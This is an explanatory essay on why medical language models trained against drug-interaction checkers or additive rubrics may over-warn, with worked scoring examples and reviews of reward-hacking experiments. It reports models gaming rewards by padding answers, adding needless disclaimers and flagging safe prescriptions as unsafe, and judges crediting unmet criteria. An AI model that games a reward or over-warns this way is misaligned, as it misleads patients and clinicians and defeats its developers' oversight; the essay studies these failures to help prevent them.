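# Over-warning by medical AI models trained against drug-interaction checkers, and what clinical alert fatigue teaches about it

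## What is an interaction checker, and how does it grade a model?

An interaction checker is a program that compares a list of medicines with a database of known drug interactions and returns every pair it finds. Hospitals run these checkers inside their prescribing software, which shows the prescriber an alert when there is a match. Developers can also use the same databases to score a language model's answers, then train the model towards higher scores. The worry is that a model trained this way would warn about nearly everything, a problem hospitals have some experience with. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians ignore or dismiss up to 90% of interaction alerts, mainly because they do not consider them relevant.

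### What a database stores about a pair of drugs

A drug–drug interaction occurs when taking one medicine changes the effect of another. Warfarin and ibuprofen are a well-documented example. Warfarin slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen belongs to a family of common painkillers, the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), that also weaken platelets, the cell fragments that plug damaged blood vessels. Taking both drugs therefore impairs two of the patient's defences against bleeding.

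Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, use warfarin and NSAIDs to show what a good database entry should hold. In slightly simplified form, their entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry for warfarin with an NSAID |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | The antiplatelet effect of the NSAID adds to the anticoagulant effect of warfarin |
| Consequence | Bleeding, including in the gut and the brain |
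| Seriousness | Serious, because bleeding can kill or disable |
| Type of action | Consider alternatives |
| Advice | For pain or fever, consider acetaminophen (paracetamol); if the NSAID continues, monitor the INR, a blood test of clotting |
| Modifying factors | Diclofenac applied to the skin; a stomach-protecting drug taken alongside; a history of ulcers or upper gut bleeding |
| How often patients take both | 24.3% of courses of warfarin |
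| How often harm follows | Upper gut bleeding about three times as likely as on warfarin alone |

A patient who rubs diclofenac gel on a sore knee and a patient with a past ulcer who takes ibuprofen every day both match this entry, but the modifying factors mean that their risks clearly differ. Chou and colleagues point out that most hospital systems issue alerts based on the pair of drugs, with little or no regard for the patient.

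Sometimes even a drug class is too broad for a single warning. Another entry from Hochheiser and colleagues pairs tyrosine kinase inhibitors, a family of cancer drugs, with proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. According to the entry, imatinib requires no special precautions, but bosutinib and dasatinib should be combined with a proton pump inhibitor only when the benefit outweighs the risk. Both frequency fields for this pair are marked "Unknown", and the researchers expect accurate counts to be missing for most pairs. Databases also differ in which pairs they list.

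### Severity tiers

Databases grade each pair of drugs because a prescriber in a hurry will not read eight fields. UpToDate, a reference service that hospitals subscribe to, uses letters. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) lists the grades B (no action needed), C (monitor therapy), D (consider therapy modification) and X (avoid combination). Another grade, A, marks pairs with no known interaction. The underlying database is also called Lexicomp.

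*Prevalence and factors associated with potential drug-drug interactions in prescriptions* reproduces the fuller wording of the tiers. In tier C, the benefits of the combination often outweigh the risks, and the prescriber needs a monitoring plan. In tier D, the prescriber needs to assess the individual patient and then take a definite step, such as monitoring more closely, changing the dose or choosing another drug.

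Most drug pairs that pharmacists question rank well below the top of this scale. *Analysis of interaction risks of patients with polypharmacy and the pharmacist interventions*, a study of medication reviews in Hungarian community pharmacies, reports the tiers of 531 pairs. Of these, 42.0% were in tier C, 13.0% in D and only 1.9% in X. Another 37.1% were in A or B, the tiers that call for no action. Pharmacists had already picked out these pairs, so they are not a random sample of what patients take.

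A tier is assigned to a pair of drugs without regard to the patient, so it is an imperfect guide to whether a warning is clinically irrelevant. A warning is clinically irrelevant if it should change nothing in this patient's treatment, monitoring or behaviour, even if it is true in general. A tier B warning comes close to this by definition. A tier C warning may be irrelevant, depending on the patient. For example, advice to monitor potassium adds nothing if the ward already measures the patient's potassium every morning.

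### Why long medicine lists produce so many matches

An interaction checker examines medicines in pairs, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of medicines. Each of n medicines can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. Four medicines make 6 pairs, eight make 28, and sixteen make 120.

Eight medicines is a realistic number, since it was the median among the 101 intensive-care patients whom Ceylan and colleagues studied. *GRAIN* (2026), a paper on software that recommends medicines, describes the check as a short loop that looks up each pair once in a table and adds one to the count if the table marks the pair as interacting. Most of the 28 pairs will usually not be marked. But going from eight medicines to sixteen raises the number of pairs to 120, so the checker has more than four times as many chances to find an interaction.

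### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model from scores, without showing it correct answers to copy. The model being trained is called the policy, because it chooses an answer to each prompt and receives a reward for it. In the medical experiments discussed here, the cycle runs roughly as follows.

1. The policy receives a prompt, for example a question from someone on warfarin who wants to take ibuprofen for a bad back.
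2. It produces several answers to that one prompt. They differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores each answer.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the group. It then adjusts the policy so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the usual algorithm for this. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and adjusts the model according to how far each answer's score is from the group average, relative to the spread of the group's scores. It also limits how much a single update can change the model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical and other rubrics, sampled 8 answers to each of 64 prompts at every step over 300 steps, for a total of 153,600 scored answers.

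This procedure uses no information about why an answer scored well. If the four highest-scoring answers out of eight happen to be the four that list the most interactions, the model becomes more likely to list interactions, whether or not the reward was meant to encourage that.

### Rubrics and the additive formula

Mathematics has answers that a program can check. Medical advice mostly does not, so developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which the judge marks the answer. For each criterion the judge returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls the usual way of combining these marks explicit aggregation; the plainer name is additive scoring. In the form that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives, the reward is

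$$R = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *s* the judge's mark. Good things have positive weights and bad things negative ones. The denominator adds up the positive weights only, so a perfect answer scores 1, and clipping replaces anything below 0 with 0.

Suppose a rubric for the patient with the bad back gives 10 points for telling her not to take ibuprofen until she has spoken to whoever manages her warfarin, 5 for naming the risk of bleeding and 5 for suggesting acetaminophen. It subtracts 5 for telling her to stop the warfarin. An answer that meets the first two criteria but also tells her to stop the warfarin scores (10 + 5 − 5)/20, or 0.5. Without that advice, it would score 0.75.

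*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that awards points for each bad thing avoided and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. The same answer then scores 15/25, or 0.6, and would score 0.8 without the blunder. Both versions rank answers to a given prompt the same way, except where clipping has set several poor answers to zero. Since GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, the choice between the two versions matters less than it seems.

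The rubric's contents matter much more. Both formulas allow penalties, but every weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' datasets was positive. All the criteria that earn points in my invented rubric are also presence-based, meaning an answer meets them by including something.

An answer meets an absence-based criterion by leaving something out, such as a false claim or a needless warning.

### HealthBench

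The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025. In *Dissecting HealthBench*, Liu and Liu (2025) count 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, the work of 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a company's evaluation of its own medical assistant, walk through a case that shows the negative points at work. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the blood pressure is falling. The rubric they print has four criteria:

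- calling for emergency help in the first sentence or two earns 10 points
- failing to direct the user to emergency help costs 10
- mentioning fluid resuscitation earns 7
- giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8

The assistant mentioned fluids but did not call for help or give a dose. It scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

Accounts differ on whether a negative score like that −0.12 is clipped to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each conversation at zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official protocol, lets individual conversations go negative and clips only their average. The difference is minor when the score is used as a test but matters more when it is used as a training reward, because if each conversation is clipped, an answer already at zero loses nothing for a further fault.

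HealthBench has criteria specific to each conversation and a smaller set of consensus criteria that physicians agreed on and that recur across conversations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scores the two kinds separately, using the specific criteria to measure how much an answer covers and the consensus criteria to measure whether it gets the main decision right.

HealthBench tests medical advice in general and is not an interaction checker, so applying its results to drug interactions requires an inference. Liu and Liu found 1,429 mentions of medicines in its 5,000 conversations, including only 22 of warfarin.

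### Penalising bad prescriptions and rewarding warnings

Developers can use a checker to penalise a model for recommending drugs that interact. The model reads a patient's record and proposes a set of medicines, the checker counts the interacting pairs in the set, and a high count lowers the score. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (2025) gives a language model this task and also requires the set to stay close to what the doctor prescribed. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the same skill with a database of 28,781 interactions. The model must choose among three medicines, one of which would treat the complaint but put the patient at risk. A model that exploits this kind of penalty would tend to prescribe too little. In the loop from *GRAIN*, for example, a set with a single drug contains no pairs, so it gets a perfect interaction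 rate of zero.

Developers can also use a checker to reward a model for mentioning interactions in its answer. In this case, the patient's medicines are fixed, and the model is graded on what it writes about them. The checker finds the pairs it lists as interacting, and each pair becomes a criterion such as "mentions that these two drugs interact", perhaps weighted by the interaction's tier. Over-warning is a problem with this method. It means giving so many warnings that matter little for the patient that the answer becomes less useful or less safe.

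No published experiment appears to have trained a model to write advice under exactly this scheme. The nearest is *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to reward models for naming the right risks in a prescription. The models read a patient profile and a proposed drug, then return a rationale, a verdict of safe or unsafe, and yes-or-no flags for 17 kinds of risk, including drug interactions. The correct flags are based on two drug references, Drugs.com and DrugBank. About half of the safe cases look dangerous, and a model that flags everything gets them wrong. These flags are still much narrower than a paragraph of advice, which has no fixed list of items to fill in.

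### Measuring warnings

Suppose a patient takes eight medicines, which form 28 pairs. Four of those pairs warrant a warning, and a model warns about 6 pairs, including 3 of those 4. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were warranted, is 3 in 6, or 50%. Its recall, the share of the warranted warnings that it gave, is 3 in 4, or 75%. Medical papers call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity". A model that warned about all 28 pairs would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 14%.

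Hospitals seldom know which alerts were warranted, so they measure the override rate, which is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without changing the order. This rate is a rough measure of imprecision because, as Chou and colleagues note, clinicians also dismiss alerts they should have acted on.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen with rubrics. In the first, the judge gives credit for criteria that the answer does not meet, which a better judge can largely fix. In the second, the judge marks every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters. A model that lists 28 true interactions, for a rubric that only covers whether interactions are mentioned, would be hacking the reward in the second way, and a more accurate judge would give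 it the same high score.

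## Why does listing every interaction raise the score?

A model trained against an interaction checker can raise its score by listing every interaction, provided that four things are true:

- the answer earns points for each interaction it names
- a needless warning costs nothing
- extra text is cheap to produce
- training makes high-scoring behaviour more common

The premise that each listed interaction earns points is true by design, because developers decide what earns points when they build the reward. The other three premises are open to objections.

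### The rule when warnings are free

Suppose a policy has written most of an answer and could add one more warning. Let *p* be the probability that this warning matches a criterion the answer does not yet meet, *w* the weight of that criterion, and *W* the sum of all the positive weights. Under additive scoring, adding the warning changes the expected score by

$$\Delta = \frac{p\,w}{W}$$

A probability cannot be negative, and criteria that reward warnings have positive weights, so Δ is never below zero. A warning that matches no criterion leaves the score unchanged. The same reasoning applies to each additional warning, so no answer scores higher on average than the one that lists every interaction.

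Under this rule, a warning is worth adding even if it has only a 2% chance of matching the database. A penalty for needless warnings would create a minimum probability for adding one. The formula also doesn't include whether a warning matters to the patient, since *p* is only the chance that it matches the database.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make a similar argument about guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing maximises the expected score. A list of warnings can include every guess, whereas an exam question usually allows only one.

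*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of precision and recall. An additive score measures recall, because it is the weighted share of the wanted content that an answer covers. It measures precision only if some criterion names a fault.

Some points are also easier to earn than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to stay hydrated. Both can earn the same number of points, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model may not reliably have, while the reminder takes almost nothing beyond what it learned in earlier training. The paper presents this as an argument about the training objective and does not claim to prove where training will end up. Naming a well-known drug interaction is more like giving the reminder than making the decision, which is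 closer to working out whether the interaction matters for a particular patient.

### An invented patient with eight medicines

In an invented case, a patient takes eight medicines, which form 28 pairs. The database lists 20 of those pairs as interacting: 2 severe, 6 moderate and 12 minor. Only the two severe pairs and one of the moderate pairs need any action in this patient. The rubric gives one point for each listed pair that the answer names.

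| What the answer names | Score | Precision for this patient | Interactions needing action that it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three pairs that need action | 3/20 (15%) | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| All severe and moderate pairs | 8/20 (40%) | 38% | 3 of 3 |
| Only the minor pairs | 12/20 (60%) | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| All 20 listed pairs | 20/20 (100%) | 15% | 3 of 3 |
| All 28 pairs | 20/20 (100%) | 11% | 3 of 3 |

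The answer a good pharmacist would give gets the lowest score in the table. An answer that lists the twelve minor interactions and leaves out everything important scores four times as high.

Most patients would have fewer than 20 listed pairs out of 28. If the database listed only six, the selective answer would score 3/6, or 50%, and the gap would be smaller, but the exhaustive answer would still score higher.

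### Are needless warnings really free?

Listing extra interactions lowers the score very little under general medical rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check whether something is absent carried 8.6%. On HealthBench the split was less extreme, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

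Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing the facts an answer should contain is easy compared with listing all the ways it could become bloated, tangential or misleading. A true but irrelevant warning passes any check for false claims, so it loses points only if somebody foresaw it and wrote a criterion against it. In one evaluation of a medical rubric reward, even recommending an unwarranted high-risk test left the score almost unchanged.

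A reward built from an interaction database would probably be even more one-sided, because the database lists interactions to mention but not which warnings a particular patient can do without.

Developers commonly build rewards so that listing more interactions raises the score, but they can add a penalty for listing too many. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an account of training a medical model at Alibaba, describes a similar penalty for a component that extracts factual claims from an answer. The developers reward the component for agreeing with human annotators and penalise it for extracting too many claims.

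### What if the judge marks down a buried warning?

The derivation assumes that adding a warning doesn't change the score for the rest of the answer. That may be wrong, since a reader can miss a serious warning in the middle of a long list, and a judge might not give credit for a warning placed there.

Physicians do object to this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept some HealthBench criteria out of training, and one of them is that a referral should not be buried in verbose text. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained with additive scoring replied with about 10,900 characters and failed that criterion.

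If the training reward included such a criterion, over-warning would carry some penalty, but the penalty would have to be large to change which answer scores higher. Suppose a judge gives the exhaustive answer in the invented case no credit for the three important warnings because they are buried. It still scores 17/20, against 3/20 for the selective answer. The selective answer would score higher only if the penalty for burying were more than 17 points. And if the checker is a program that searches the text for drug names, it gives the same credit wherever the names appear.

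Judges also tend to be too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive judge, with a panel of three stronger models on medical answers. GPT-4o-mini passed 10.3% of criteria that the panel failed, and failed 6.8% that the panel passed. It repeatedly made the mistake of accepting a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. A lenient judge raises *p* for a policy that lists interactions, so vague warnings also become worth adding.

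### Would a length limit or a penalty for drifting help?

A tight length limit would stop a model from adding warnings without leaving less room for others, but most limits are too loose to have this effect. Warnings of 25 words each for 20 drug pairs take 500 words. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allowed 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, enough for several thousand words.

A tight limit would cut the number of warnings, but it would not make the policy choose the right ones. If the limit allows five warnings in the invented case, any five listed pairs score 5/20, whether or not they include the three that need action. A model may well list the famous, dangerous interactions first, but the reward doesn't encourage this.

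*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a related test on general medical questions. Halving the response limit made the trained model's answers 42% shorter, but their score for getting the main decision right rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The untrained model scored 54.1.

Developers can also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's word choices move away from those of the starting model. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It limits how far the policy can go towards listing everything, but it also penalizes useful changes. In the same study, a KL penalty restored good decisions only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning, and the model's coverage and length also moved back towards what they were before training. If the starting model already over-warns, staying close to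 it preserves the problem.

### Does training find the strategy?

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, so the policy can't learn a strategy that never appears in its answers, even if that strategy would score highest. A policy that normally names four interactions will hardly ever produce a list of 20 by chance.

Suppose eight sampled answers for the invented patient name 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 of the 20 listed pairs. The average score is 5/20, so training favours the answers with six and seven pairs and discourages the one with three, even if those three are exactly the ones that need action. In the next round the average will probably be higher, and an answer with five pairs may now fall below it. So training penalises an answer for leaving out a needless warning but not for including one, and the penalty grows as the other answers get longer.

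The clearest experimental test comes from chemistry. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a language model with about 7 billion parameters learned to answer questions by calling software tools, for example to look up a compound or compute its mass. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average. One version of the reward gave credit for each required call and did not penalize extra ones.

After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats. Recall was 98% and precision 20%. In 97% of attempts, the model used up its allowance of calls without answering. When the researchers added precision to the reward, the model made about three calls per question.

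This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and it concerns tool calls rather than medical warnings. But the reward had the same structure as the no-penalty checker, and the model developed this behavior during training. Before training, its precision was 85% and its recall 86%.

### Telling over-warning apart from similar behaviour

Several other kinds of answer look like over-warning, but a score that counts listed pairs treats them differently.

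| Behaviour | What the answer does | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Over-warning | Names true interactions that change nothing for this patient | Rises with each one |
| Justified caution | Names an interaction that should change treatment, monitoring or behaviour | Rises by the same amount |
| Refusal | Says to ask a pharmacist and names no interactions | Stays at zero |
| Wordiness | Spends three paragraphs on one interaction | Rises once, then stops |
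| Inventing interactions | Names pairs that do not interact | No change, unless the judge makes a mistake |

The same warning can be justified caution for one patient and over-warning for another. Khosravi and colleagues give the example of ibuprofen at 400 mg, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with impaired kidneys. A warning about kidneys is needless if the patient's record shows normal kidney function, but it is reasonable to ask about them if the record doesn't mention them.

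People sometimes call a model "overcautious" when it refuses too often or when it warns too much. Training against a checker that doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings discourages refusal, because an answer that names no interactions earns no points. A developer who sees more refusals after such training should look for another cause.

Wordiness often accompanies over-warning but is a separate fault. A compact table can hold twenty needless warnings, while a patient starting warfarin may need a long explanation of a single interaction. Judging responses by character count would therefore penalize the useful explanation and miss the needless warnings.

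Invented interactions are the easiest of these to confuse with over-warning, because the scoring rule penalizes neither. In the hypothetical example, naming all 28 pairs scores the same as naming only the 20 listed ones. The scoring therefore favors guessing when a model cannot tell which pairs are listed, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. Fact-checking should catch the invented interactions, but it will not catch the other needless warnings, because those are true.

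Research on factual accuracy has met the same problem. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for accurate claims and then for detail as well. Both improved, but the trained model's answers beat the original model's in only 36.9% of comparisons because they included many correct statements that were less relevant to the question. Rewarding accuracy and relevance together raised that win rate to 54.4%.

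A relevance term can also be too weak to matter. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that the relevance term in another reward contributes little. In biographies, that reward rose with the number of true but off-topic claims.

### Reward hacking or an old habit?

The formal concept of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two reward functions, which can be read as the true goal and the measured proxy for it. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

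$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here *J* is the average reward that a policy earns under each function. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. The robot therefore earns more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

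The invented checker is hackable in this sense. Suppose the true value of an answer is one point for each warning that needs action, minus some harm *c* for each needless warning. Naming only the three important interactions is worth 3, and naming only the twelve minor ones is worth −12*c*, which is at most zero. The checker scores these answers 3 and 12, so it ranks the worse one higher. This is true even if needless warnings do no harm.

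The exhaustive answer is worth 3 − 17*c*, so it is worse than the selective answer only if *c* is greater than zero. The worry about over-warning depends on this condition. The incentive argument shows that the score goes up, but whether the advice gets worse depends on how needless warnings affect the people who read them, which can't be worked out algebraically.

Hackability is also very common. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy that chooses partly at random is allowed, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if one of them is constant. A developer who knows that a reward is hackable therefore has little evidence about whether hacking has happened.

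*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition better suited to that question, because it compares the policy with a starting policy. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward for the starting policy. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls this less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, writes the condition as

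$$J_r(\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r* is the true reward, π\* is the best policy for the proxy and π with the subscript "ref" is the starting policy. Suppose the starting model names the three important interactions and five needless ones, and training turns this into all 20. If needless warnings do harm, that is reward hacking. If the starting model already named all 20, the trained model's answers are just as bad for the patient, but the reward did not cause it.

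A model could easily learn to list every interaction by imitating drug leaflets and reference works, which list interactions for every possible patient. Khosravi and colleagues found that over-flagging can appear before any reward is involved. After they trained models to copy worked examples of prescription checks, the models tended to call safe prescriptions unsafe simply because a patient had a chronic condition or took several drugs. For one small general model, Qwen3-4B, the share of safe cases flagged as unsafe rose from 10.0% to 24.6%. Reinforcement learning with a reward that included penalties then lowered it to 12.9%.

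Another model, ShieldGemma-2B, originally had a false alarm rate of 56.4%, which fell to 15.4% after training on worked examples. The same reinforcement learning then raised it to 40.1%. The effect of reinforcement learning has to be measured from the 15.4% rate, because a comparison with the original model would show a decrease. Calling the increase reward hacking would also require evidence that the reward rose along with the false alarms.

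## Has training been seen to produce this behaviour?

Training has made a medical model write longer answers with many more disclaimers, and judges rated those answers worse. The fullest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a model on general medical rubrics and compared its answers before and after. Nobody appears to have shown the same effect for drug-interaction warnings. Most experiments that train on interaction data score a model on the drugs it picks, and the one experiment that rewards naming risks gives mixed results.

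### Separating a bad judge from a bad rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts that each had a rubric. They ran GRPO twice from the same starting point, once with GPT-4o-mini marking the answers and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate and more expensive judge. They also trained on science questions with each judge.

Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then assessed the results. This panel took no part in training, so the policy had no chance to adapt to its habits. It assessed the answers in two ways:

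- With the rubric, the panel marked the same criteria as the training judge. Any disagreement here is about whether an answer meets a criterion.
- Without the rubric, the panel compared the trained model's answer with the untrained model's and rated both for general quality.

If the panel picks the trained model's answer when using the rubric and the untrained model's answer when not using it, the rubric probably caused the difference, because the same three models made both comparisons.

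### Credit for criteria the answer did not meet

In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, a growing share of the policy's gains came from points the judge awarded by mistake. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected. That share rose from 39% early in the run to 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

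The 65% covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that most of the final score was false. The policy's reward, as marked by the panel, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of the GPT-4o-mini run, then fell to 0.36. Its HealthBench score likewise rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. Early training improved the answers by these measures, but later training raised only the score from GPT-4o-mini.

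A larger policy model did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with policy models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrongly credited new criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

They also sorted 53,447 wrong credits from all four runs by type. In 36.0% of cases the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 34.6% it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

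This could affect interaction warnings, although the experiment did not test them. For example, a criterion might require the answer to explain that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in patients taking warfarin and to suggest acetaminophen. A judge that makes these mistakes might give full credit for the bleeding risk alone, or for a remark that painkillers can be a problem with blood thinners. Training would then give the policy no extra reward for writing the more useful warning.

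### Worse answers under accurate marking

The run with GPT-OSS-120B is more relevant to over-warning, because even an accurate judge would pass a list of true but needless warnings. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

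The ratings without the rubric show what changed. The last column repeats the comparison on HealthBench prompts, using the same trained model.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Change after training | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
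| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, completeness was the only quality that improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in a separate experiment.

Using a better training judge reduced the drop in overall quality in the medical runs, from 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini to about one point with GPT-OSS-120B. But a developer who watched only the rubric score would have seen no reason to stop the GPT-OSS-120B run, because that score stayed in line with the panel's marking.

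Some of the fall in quality reflects how Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the panel. They told the judges to count padding against both conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable, but they meant the judges were looking for the faults that longer answers tend to have.

Length also affects the factual correctness rating, because the rating is based on the number of false claims. An answer with one or two false claims gets about 5, and an answer with five or more gets 1. So an answer that triples in length can lose several points even if it is just as accurate per sentence.

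This seems to be at least part of what happened. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but there was almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). The extra errors still matter, since a patient can act on any of them, but these figures are little evidence that the model became more careless.

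### Safety disclaimers

The criteria closest to interaction warnings reward safety disclaimers, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before doing anything. These showed the largest gain of all the kinds of criteria.

| What the criterion checks | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
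| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gains came on disclaimers and topic mentions, which require the least knowledge of the case. Disclaimers carried less than a tenth of the total weight but accounted for just over a fifth of the total weighted improvement.

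The panel's safety rating fell by 0.15 points despite the extra disclaimers. The lowest mark on its scale is for answers that offer dangerous advice or lack critical warnings, and the highest is for answers with appropriate caveats, so useful disclaimers should have raised the rating. On HealthBench, the share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 45.4% to 56.2%, but the safety rating barely changed.

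This has at least two possible explanations. The disclaimers may have added little that mattered, or they may have helped while new errors did harm. An average rating can't show which happened. The untrained model also started at 5.76 out of 7, which left limited room to improve.

The experiment shows that a policy readily learns to add cautionary text when such text earns points. The figures in the table do not show over-warning in the strict sense, because Mahmoud and colleagues counted only the disclaimers that the rubric required. However, a physician would not necessarily have wanted those disclaimers, since the rubrics come from RubricHub, a collection that a program generated from reference answers.

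### Does the balance of the rubric explain the decline?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the model got worse because presence-based criteria carry about 90% of the weight in their rubrics. After training, the share of presence-based criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Among answers to the same prompt, length also had a correlation of 0.53 with meeting presence-based criteria, but about zero with meeting absence-based criteria.

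We would expect this result if the balance of the rubric caused the decline, but it doesn't prove that, because no run changed only the balance. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and name reweighting the criteria and adding negative ones as the next experiments.

Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench only for testing, so its results do not provide such an experiment. HealthBench is more evenly balanced, and quality declined much less there, but the policy had learned from the lopsided rubrics in both cases. The smaller decline may therefore have more to do with the prompts than with the penalties.

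The experiment has other limits that matter for applying it to interaction checkers:

- There was one training run for each setting, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.
- Language models made all the quality comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on whether an answer meets a criterion, which is a different task from judging which of two answers is better overall.
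- The larger policies trained only with GPT-4o-mini. It's unclear whether a larger model with an accurate judge would show the same loss of quality.
- No reward came from an interaction checker, and no measurement counted interaction warnings.

The third limit seems the most important for developers today, because a 7-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the models most people use. A more capable model might earn the rubric's points in fewer words, but it might also be better at finding every available point.

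### Penalties for choosing drugs that interact

The language model in *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* recommends medicines by editing a prescription one drug at a time. After each addition or removal, the current set of drugs gets a score:

$$\varphi = J - \alpha D - \beta U$$

Here *J* measures overlap with the doctor's prescription. It is the number of drugs in both sets divided by the number in either. *D* is the share of drug pairs in the set that interact, and *U* is the share of drugs outside a permitted list. The developers choose α and β, and training rewards the model for each change that raises the score.

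Suppose the doctor prescribed eight drugs, which form 28 pairs. Three of the pairs interact, and one drug is in two of them. If the model proposes the same eight drugs, *J* is 1 and *D* is 3/28, or 10.7%. If it drops the drug with two interactions, *J* falls to 7/8 and *D* falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. Dropping the drug gives a higher score only if α is more than about 2.1.

The penalty can also favour adding a drug. A ninth drug that interacts with nothing adds eight harmless pairs, so *D* falls from 10.7% to 8.3% even though the three interactions remain. The overlap term discourages this, because the doctor did not prescribe the extra drug.

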